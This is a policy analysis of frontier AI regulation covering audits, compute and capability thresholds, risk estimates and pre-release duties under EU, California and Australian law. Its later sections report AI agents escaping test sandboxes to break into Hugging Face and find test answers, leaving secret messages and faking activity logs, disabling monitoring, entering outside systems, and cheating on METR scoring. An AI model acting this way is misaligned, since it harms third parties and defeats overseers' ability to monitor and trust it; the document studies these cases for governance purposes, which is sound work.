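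The company also controls the tests. According to a log in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) had updated some of its alignment evaluations by 22 September, less than three weeks after release, and added the model's results on the new versions. Updating a poor test is sensible, but outsiders need access to both versions to tell whether the new one is better or just easier.

Supporters of developer-written triggers reply that independent auditors can do the verifying. Illinois will require an annual audit of large developers from 2028. If the auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with lenient thresholds could pass every year. Anthropic already plans to pay an outside party for a similar check roughly once a year, which will review whether it followed its policy's main procedures but not whether the results were safe.

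In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose more demanding audits, in which auditors would verify a company's claims and also judge its practices against the law and industry best practice. They would examine the whole organisation, including models used internally and how executives make safety decisions. An auditor could then report that a company had followed its own threshold but set it too high.

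The proposal has four levels of assurance. It recommends level 1, which corresponds to today's best practice, for frontier AI in general. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information, so that they depend less on the company's word, and the proposal recommends that the leading developers reach it soon. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, so for several years auditors may be able to detect carelessness more reliably than dishonesty.

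An auditor that depends on a few large developers for its income also has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues would stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor, make staff wait before moving between auditing and industry, and require auditors to disclose financial ties. They also want a non-profit body that follows government-approved standards to supervise the auditors.

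Two California bills from 2025 addressed parts of this problem. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have gained a defence in some injury lawsuits. Certifiers rather than developers would have chosen the standard, though they might have competed for customers by setting less demanding ones. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct, which addressed auditors' independence more than the thresholds they apply.

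President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed its auditor after an unwelcome report would face criticism but no penalty under it. The accord therefore answers the objection less well than Illinois's audits do, although it could encourage companies to start working with auditors before 2028.

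### Which uncovered cases a framework reaches

A company's framework can cover those of its models that a compute threshold misses. OpenAI's framework applies to distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability, whatever their training compute. If OpenAI built the efficient model in Case A, it would have to test the model under its own rules. It is less certain that the state could penalise OpenAI for failing to test it, because SB 53 requires a framework for frontier models, and this model would not be one.

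Frameworks are also useful for the unreleased model in Case D. OpenAI covers agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance the frontier. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. Both commitments give the public information that the state laws don't clearly require, but each company decides for itself what counts as substantial or significant.

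The newcomer in Case A, the biology company in Case B and the smaller developer in Case C don't have to write a framework, but they could affect the frameworks of companies that do. OpenAI reserves the right to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. If the newcomer released a High cyber model with no safeguards, OpenAI could meet that last condition with very little protection.

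## Whether compute, capability tests or risk estimates pick out the dangerous models

A regime that relies on fixed triggers alone needs them to catch nearly every dangerous model, because no special duties would apply to any they miss. The other positions depend less on the triggers' accuracy, but they still need someone to recognise a dangerous model, either an official deciding whether to designate it or a company applying its own thresholds.

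A trigger can miss a dangerous model or cover so many harmless ones that officials can't examine them properly. Compute thresholds do both, and the number of models above them is growing quickly.

### How many models the thresholds will cover

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed various compute thresholds through 2028. They started with the computing power used for all AI work and assumed it would grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is an average of two estimates, 3.4-fold from an analysis of chip supply and spending and 6.3-fold from past training runs, with the lower estimate given three times the weight of the higher one. They then assumed that 40% of the computing power would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

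Next, they divided the training total among models of different sizes, assuming that past patterns would continue. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest run used about 90% of training compute. They also had to guess how much of each year's total the largest run would use, and let this vary mostly between 5% and 50%. A low share means that several developers can afford runs of similar size, so more models pass the threshold. Running the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions gave these medians and 90% intervals:

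| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The method's intervals contained every count observed from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because Kumar and Manning had fitted the method to data that included those years. The 2024 result is more persuasive. They had not fitted the method to 2024 data, although they did fix the size of that year's largest training run, and it gave 23 models above 10^25 operations when the actual count was 24.

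Epoch AI has since identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and 22 more that it thinks are below that threshold but could be above it. The newest models on its list date from about mid-2025. The midpoint between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 is 34, so the forecast was about right at that point, but the list is too old to show whether growth has matched it in 2026. Only two of the 33 models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have a numerical estimate above 10^26, and Epoch AI calls the Claude estimate speculative.

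The projection that Maldonado cites, about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, is from Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It is a median, with 10 and 80 as plausible extremes. It is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts use Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they could share its errors. The database probably omits some models, especially those far behind the frontier, but some it includes may never be offered in Europe or the United States.

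Growth on this scale would strain regulators. If the EU's enforcement unit still had 36 staff at the end of 2026, each would have to follow about two models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, while also handling investigations and correspondence with companies.

### A threshold that moves with the frontier

A legislature could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning describe a regulator that looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies extra duties to every new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. This would cover about 15 new models a year (last column of the table). Their medians imply that a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 48 new models in 2028 alone, and a threshold of 10^26 about 34.

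Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run keeps the workload steady, but it can leave out a model that is no less able to help someone build a weapon than one covered a year earlier. Suppose the largest run is 5 × 10^26 operations one year and 2 × 10^27 the next. The threshold rises from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so a new model trained with 10^26 operations is covered in the first year but not in the second.

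Kumar and Manning note that the choice depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from its absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. For cyberattacks, relative position may matter a lot, because defenders can use the newest models to find and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. It matters much less for biological weapons, because defenders can't use a better model to vaccinate a population against a virus nobody has seen.

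A moving threshold also requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training run. Outsiders often have to guess, and Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. The regulator could require the leading developers to report their figures privately, and it could then publish the threshold every quarter.

### How closely compute tracks capability

To fill in missing compute figures, Epoch AI tested how well a model's benchmark scores predict its training compute. It took models whose compute was known, hid one figure at a time and estimated it from the scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so a model trained with 10^25 operations could easily perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 or 2 × 10^25.

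That is accurate enough to tell a frontier model from one trained with a thousandth of the compute, but not to sort models close to a threshold. Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 operations, which is below Europe's threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 and scored like a model with 4.6 times as much. Epoch AI also fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, so the link between compute and scores would probably be looser across models of all kinds and years.

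### Why a model below the line can match one above it

A developer can get more capability from the same training compute through better algorithms, distillation, further training or more computation when the model is used. European and Californian law treat these differently.

| Source of extra capability | Does the EU count the compute? | Does California count the compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | No | No |
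| Distillation from a larger model | Only the private training data that the larger model generates, not the larger model's own training | The statute mentions neither |
| Further training | Yes, if it takes place before deployment | Yes |
| More computation at the time of use | No | No |

**Better algorithms** let a developer reach the same result with fewer operations, for instance through a more efficient network design. A compute threshold doesn't reflect this gain, because the saved operations never take place. The European Commission (2025) also lets developers leave out the compute used for exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. A company could use 2 × 10^25 operations on experiments, discover a better method and train the final model with 9 × 10^24, and its counted total would be below the threshold.

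Developers can also save compute by enlarging a small trained model instead of training a large one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that this saves between 20% and 76%. The Commission's guidelines, published later that year, limit this advantage by counting the operations that went into the existing weights.

**Distillation** passes on some of what a large model has learned without repeating its training. Suppose a company has a 400-billion-parameter model that it trained with 7.2 × 10^25 operations. It uses the model to write a trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, that takes

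2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 operations.

The company then uses 1.8 × 10^24 floating-point operations to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including the new data. The total under the European rules is 2.6 × 10^24, about a quarter of the threshold. If the company published the generated data, even the 8 × 10^23 operations used to generate it would not count, because the Commission excludes compute used to make publicly accessible data.

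The rules can produce odd results. If a developer trains two models separately with 6 × 10^24 operations each and then averages their weights, the Commission adds the two figures. The merged model then exceeds the threshold at 1.2 × 10^25 operations, while a model distilled from a far stronger one does not.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for up to a tenfold reduction in compute when a developer reuses a model in this way. Multiplying the distilled model's 1.8 × 10^24 operations by ten would put it above the European threshold. But the same correction would also put any other distilled model above 10^24 operations over the threshold, and many of those are small, harmless products.

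**Further training** is the one source of extra capability that both laws count. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning with 14.4% as much compute as the original training improves a model's general performance by only about 2%. Gains on narrow tasks can be much larger. They cite Minerva, a language model that improved substantially at mathematics after extra training that used less than a tenth of the original compute. A dangerous skill may be just as narrow, so a developer could add it without using enough compute to approach a threshold.

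According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 2 × 10^25. Another company could therefore use 1.9 × 10^25 operations to modify it, nearly twice the systemic-risk threshold, without taking on a provider's duties.

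**More computation at the time of use** improves results because the model can reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the most economical amount of this computation can usually replace about 99% of training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26, though only within limits, since longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned.

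This matters most when somebody needs only a few good answers. A 100-billion-parameter model uses about 2 × 10^14 operations to write 1,000 tokens. Using a thousand times as many would take one H100 chip about ten minutes at a third of its peak speed, and cost 34 cents at $2 an hour. A company that answered ten million questions a day this way would spend $3.4 million, so it probably wouldn't offer the service to everyone, but an attacker with 300 questions would pay about $100.

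*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) surveyed the EU threshold, the revoked US order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches duties to the computation used when running a model. A law could hardly count this computation before training, since users decide later how much to buy. Testers can account for it better by giving the model a large computing budget when they measure what it can do.

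### How soon open models catch up

These techniques help explain why models with downloadable weights stay close to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a gap of four to eight months in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December. Both estimates are about a year old, so the gap may have changed.

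Public benchmarks may also make open models look closer to the leading models than they are, because developers can tune a model to do well on them. But even if the true gap were a year, a dangerous capability that first appeared in a large company's model in January could be in a model anyone can download by the next January. That second model might come from a small company and might have used less compute than the original.

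The lag gives some support to fixed triggers. If new dangers nearly always appear first in models above the line, reports from covered companies give everyone else a few months' warning, which hospitals and software companies can use to prepare. The warning is much less useful if the only remedy is a new statute, because passing one takes longer than the lag.

### Hooker's criticism and the reply

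Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Pistillo and Villalobos quote her argument that many techniques greatly improve performance but are "completely ignored by compute thresholds". Ansari summarises her broader claim that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk.

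Epoch AI's list also supports her second point. Three of the 33 models above 10^25 operations are the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. They could help people make convincing fakes but are unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen or break into a power station.

Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, reply that nobody has a better first filter that is available before training and costs as little. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the same argument in treaty proposals, along with disagreement about whether to count computation after the main training run.

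This is a good answer for general-purpose models. Hooker's examples of progress show that the filter needs regular adjustment and a second stage, but they don't identify a replacement. Lowering the compute threshold far enough to catch most of the efficient models would cover many more models overall. In May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, about ten times as many as it had found above 10^25.

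Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates, this would cut the number of models above the threshold at the end of 2026 from 77 to 24. Supervision would be easier, but officials would need another way to find any dangerous models among the 53 that fell below it.

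The reply also depends on developers reporting their compute honestly. Ansari points out that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to verify the figures. Suppliers' invoices could confirm many of the figures, but not those of a company that trains on its own chips or splits the work among several providers.

### Why biology models need a different test

The claim that no cheap alternative exists is much weaker for specialised biology models. The Arc Institute and its collaborators released Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, in 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The standard formula puts its training compute at roughly 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of Europe's threshold and about a fiftieth of California's. Epoch AI looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none.

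Evo 2's developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. Including them would have barely changed the training compute, but would probably have made the model more useful for designing a dangerous virus. For a model like this, the contents of the dataset are a better indicator of danger than training compute, and the developer knows those contents before training starts.

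As in Case B, the definitions in force mostly exclude such models regardless of how much compute they used. According to a European Commission summary, a model counts as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. This covers video generators but not models that produce only DNA sequences. In California, a model that works with DNA from many species might count as having a broad dataset, but SB 53, in AGORA's copy, also requires a foundation model to be designed for general outputs.

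A legislature could write a trigger that covers models trained on the genomes of listed human and animal viruses, perhaps with a low compute floor to exclude student projects. This would still be a rule, so a developer could check in advance whether it applied. It would also cover useful work, such as vaccine research, so the first duty should be light, such as notifying the regulator. Since the weights of some biology models are public, the rule would have to apply to anyone who later trains them on listed genomes left out of the original training. It wouldn't cover general chatbots that help people plan an attack, which need their own tests.

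### What capability tests measure

A capability trigger can catch dangerous models that were trained with little compute. If a small model can carry out a cyberattack, a good test will reveal that. But the result depends heavily on how testers run and score the test.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided an example in June 2026. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To find the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

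OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for instance by exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring. METR's June estimate of the model's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated those attempts. METR did not consider the figures robust. A law that imposed extra duties on models with time horizons above 40 hours would have covered GPT-5.6 Sol under only one of the two scoring methods.

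Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten tasks of the same length. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the testers discard the four cheating attempts.

Counting cheating as failure makes less sense for a safety regulator than for an employer who wants to know how much useful work the model can do. A model that finds an unexpected way around its scorer may be showing the skill that would let it escape a test environment, as OpenAI's models did before they broke into Hugging Face. A regulator should probably require both figures and treat a wide gap between them as a reason to investigate.

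Small samples add uncertainty. If a model solves 15 of 30 tasks, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. With a pass mark of 60%, the model would not meet the trigger, but it could easily score above 60% on another 30 tasks of the same difficulty. Regulators can narrow the range with more tasks, but long tasks are expensive to write, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current task set.

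Even a precise test covers only the danger it was designed for. A test of virus design would identify a biology model that the Joint Research Centre's general score missed, but only if someone thought to run it. With hundreds of candidates, a regulator needs a quick way to decide which models to test and for what. Capability tests therefore depend on a first filter, even if some of them could use a better filter than compute.

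### Working from an acceptable level of risk

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed a more direct approach, which is to set a limit on the risk itself. Such a risk threshold might require that a model not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They think this is more principled than a capability threshold, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

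Suppose a regulator decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying the probability by the harm gives a maximum expected loss of

0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

Analysts might estimate a model's risk by multiplying the number of criminal groups able to attempt such an attack, the chance that each tries it with the model in a given year, and the extra chance of success that the model gives each attempt. If there are 20 groups, each with a 5% chance of trying, the regulator should expect one attempt a year. If the model adds 0.05 percentage points to that attempt's chance of success, the expected loss is $5 million, which is half the limit, so the model passes.

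But all three numbers are uncertain. The table shows what happens if each is three times too high or too low.

| Estimate | Added yearly chance of attack | Expected yearly loss | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each number a third as large | 0.002 percentage points | $0.2 million | Yes |
| Central estimate | 0.05 percentage points | $5 million | Yes |
| Each number three times as large | 1.35 percentage points | $135 million | No |

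Errors in the three numbers multiply, so a threefold error in each produces a 27-fold error in the result. The verdict already changes when the result is slightly more than twice the central estimate.

It can also change without any new information about the model. If the analysts consider the three rows equally likely, the average expected loss is about $47 million, nearly five times the limit. A developer could still release the model by reporting its central estimate instead of the average. A law with a risk trigger would have to specify which figure counts, or developers would choose the one that allowed release.

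The same example shows how a risk threshold could guide a capability threshold. With one attempt expected a year, the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success. Testers could not measure that directly, because they would need many thousands of realistic attacks to detect a difference of one in a thousand. They would have to test parts of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, and then judge what score corresponds to the limit. The regulator could use that score as a trigger, but it would still depend on uncertain estimates.

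One advantage of risk estimates over compute and capability tests is that they account for who can use a model. If the developer vets its customers and only two of the 20 groups can get access, the central estimate falls from $5 million to $500,000, though the model's capabilities haven't changed. If the developer publishes the weights, more groups can use the model and the estimate goes up. A capability trigger treats both releases alike unless the law adds a separate condition about access.

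For now, Koessler and colleagues are right not to base decisions on risk estimates alone. Making the estimates is still useful because it requires people to state their assumptions. Two experts who disagree about a model can see whether they differ over its abilities or over how many criminals would use it, and then look for evidence on that point.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful study would run the same tests for dangerous capabilities on models above and below the compute thresholds. Testers would remove or bypass the models' safeguards and give the models plenty of computing power when running them. They would count how many models below the thresholds had dangerous capabilities and how many above did not. Fixed triggers would need little supplementing if nearly all the dangerous models were above the thresholds, but if many were below, the law would need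 another way to cover them.

The sample would have to be large. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 imply that about 290 models fell between 10^23 and 10^25 operations. If testers picked 60 of these at random and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of the whole group, or around 14 models, were dangerous. Biology models would need a separate sample, because a general one would include so few of them.

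Researchers would also have to show that the tests predict harm. For biological weapons, they could measure whether people with access to a model do better than people without it at harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. For cyberattacks, they could check whether models with higher scores cause more damage in realistic simulated networks. If test scores didn't predict these results, a capability trigger would have no better basis than a compute threshold.

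Analysts who estimate risk need a record of past forecasts. They could predict how often criminals will use AI in common, less serious attacks, and compare the predictions with what happens over the following year. Inaccurate forecasts would be a strong reason not to base a law on these analysts' estimates, though accurate ones wouldn't prove that they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of critical safety incidents, according to AGORA's copy of SB 53. The summaries could show how often models above 10^26 operations cause such incidents, but they would provide almost no evidence about dangerous models below that threshold, because reporting is voluntary for smaller models. To find out whether its compute threshold was in the right place, a legislature would have to require incident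 reports for models below it too.

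## Whether release is the right moment for an obligation

A law can cover the right models and still impose its duties at the wrong time. Many duties on frontier models begin at release, which suits dangers that come from how customers use a model. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, with no customer involved.

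### What the law counts as release

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market". This means supplying a model in the Union for the first time in the course of business, and a free download can count. The Act's preamble also counts a developer's own model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a product and offers that product in the Union. But the preamble excludes a model that a company uses only internally, provided that the use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights.

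This makes Case D, the model used only internally, hard to classify. If the developer uses it to write code for a chatbot sold in Europe, the Commission could argue that the work is essential to the chatbot. The developer could answer that its human programmers could have written the same code.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Yet in guidelines quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission considers that a model's life cycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run". The two positions are compatible if releasing a model triggers duties that also cover its earlier training. A developer that markets a model would then have to account for how it trained the model, while one that abandons a model after training would have no duties. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a law-firm note, points out that the guidelines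 aren't binding, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A court could still interpret the research exemption more broadly.

California's equivalent term is "deploy", which SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines to exclude giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. An outside laboratory can therefore test an unreleased model without the developer having to publish a transparency report. A developer might try to stretch this exclusion by giving 5,000 businesses a preview of a model and asking for feedback. If the businesses pay for the model and rely on it in their daily work, evaluation is hardly the primary purpose, but the statute contains no test for deciding what the primary purpose is.

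### Duties that begin earlier

Some duties apply before release. In Europe, a developer may have to notify the Commission as soon as it knows that a training run will pass 10^25 operations. In California, a large developer's framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model extensively inside the company, though each developer sets its own definition of extensive use.

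The summaries of risk from internal use that large developers send the state every three months have a similar weakness. Inside Global Tech notes that SB 53 neither defines "internal use" nor expressly requires developers to assess catastrophic risk. The blog suggests that the term may refer to updating or modifying a model. That reading is probably too narrow, because the statute links internal use with models that circumvent oversight, and an agent working inside the company could do that. It is less clear whether running a safety test counts as using the model. If it doesn't, a developer could leave the dangers of its own tests out of its summaries.

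The state may also receive the information late. An assessment a developer finishes on 2 January might not reach the Office of Emergency Services until the end of March. The office must restrict access to it. According to the California State Assembly, an amendment removed assessments of internal use from the bill's public disclosure requirements, so outsiders can't tell whether any developer warned the state before the incidents of 2026.

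### Three incidents that needed no customer

In July OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own testing. OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

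The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. A duty that began at release would have applied only to GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both models took part in the same attack.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had also left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April.

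In June an OpenAI agent collecting public health data for a research task gained access to Australian government websites, including a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent opened private files of general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's own review found no access to patients' records. California's attorney general later cited the incident in a complaint about OpenAI's development and testing.

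| Incident | When it happened | Public disclosure | Notice to authorities | Duty to report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | OpenAI says it contacted law enforcement; date unclear | None under SB 53, according to the state |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | From April | 30 July | Date unclear | None under SB 53, according to press reports |
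| OpenAI's agent and Medicare | June | September, by the Australian government | 10 September | None in Australia; probably none under SB 53 |

OpenAI said it learned of the Medicare access in August. It emailed a general government address on 10 September, and the message took several more days to reach the national cybersecurity centre, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, which cites the BBC. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the email would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the access on or after 26 August. OpenAI would have missed New York's 72-hour deadline by at least a week, since even a discovery on 31 August would have required a report by 3 September.

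### Whether the incidents were reportable

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, and the attack falls outside all three. Stolen weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was. The third kind, harm from a catastrophic risk, requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

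The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to deception, and only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED describes the law as excluding the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

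According to METR's investigation, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published this on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, so the official may not have known about it. The finding makes it more plausible that OpenAI owed a report, although the state could still conclude that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. The report would have been due fifteen days after OpenAI discovered the deception, which would be 5 August if counted from OpenAI's own announcement or 10 September if counted from METR's report.

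In October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to the Associated Press. If they did so in ordinary work, the exclusion for evaluations wouldn't apply, and the only remaining question would be about catastrophic risk.

Part of the gap was deliberate. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The pending federal FRONTIER Act would not require harm for a loss of control.

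Mission Local reports that SB 53 also didn't cover the incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents took over a German website. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He wrote both bills and was running for Congress, so he had reasons to defend the earlier one. But his claim is plausible, because SB 1047 would have restricted a developer's own use of a dangerous model as well as its release.

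The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of casualties, and it includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the European market and the five datasets contained Europeans' personal data, OpenAI might have had to report the model's part in the attack. The case for a report on the unreleased model is weaker. The Commission could not have penalised a failure to report in July, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

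### California's lawsuit under general law

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under two laws that apply whether or not a company releases a model. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), one is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, which is interference with rights a community shares.

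Xinhua, citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI told state investigators its agents had escaped its control over 80 times in tests, but had made only 27 of those cases public. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If the figures are right, the public knew about only a third of the cases.

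General law can therefore apply to conduct that SB 53 did not cover, but the state did not sue until four months after the attack. It also had to get the facts from the company. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

The state wants $2,500 from each of two named defendants for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be

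80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

The court could count violations differently. It could also order OpenAI to change how it tests models or to give up profits, which might cost the company far more. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

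### What earlier duties would catch

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence for some duty before release. The organisations affected had not agreed to take part in any test, and Hugging Face had to find the intrusion itself. The danger to outsiders can be greatest before release, because a developer's newest models are often its most capable and testers may remove safeguards to find out what those models can do.

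Developers now accept part of this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report break-ins by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. In August, OpenAI also asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

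That wording would cover the Hugging Face attack. But because it joins two conditions with "and", it would not cover an agent that took over a public website without exposing anything confidential. The request also concerns monitoring, which a developer can do without telling the state what it finds.

### What earlier duties might cost

Duties before release would cover research, which the AI Act deliberately excludes. Developers train many models that they never sell. Suppose a laboratory trains 300 experimental models a year and must assess each one, which takes one person two weeks. That is 600 weeks of work, or about 13 full-time staff. A duty to report escapes would require much less work, because the laboratory would write a report only when something went wrong, though it would still have to monitor for escapes.

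Duties that apply inside a company's own laboratory are also hard to check. Outsiders can see that a company has released a model, but not what is running on its chips. An agent that escaped without harming anyone might leave traces only in the developer's logs. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim could report an attack to the state, but the victim might not know whose model was responsible.

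Voluntary access for outside investigators doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the investigators also agreed not to judge the company's safeguards or its response. A regulator would need the power to choose the dates and questions.

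Earlier duties could slow defensive work too. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between detecting a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics. If defenders had to wait even a day for permission to use a new model to look for flaws, attackers could exploit those flaws first. Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that triggers based on dangerous behaviour could lead developers to run fewer tests, because each alarming result could bring new duties.

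These are good reasons not to require a licence for every internal use. They are much weaker reasons not to require developers to isolate risky tests and report escapes, since defenders could keep working under both duties. A legislature could keep the heavier duties, such as a full published assessment, for release.

### How Australia plans to respond

Australia's government announced on 10 November that it would put duties on frontier developers during development as well as deployment (Mills, *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, 2026). It had accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare incident. One was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" that would include misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026).

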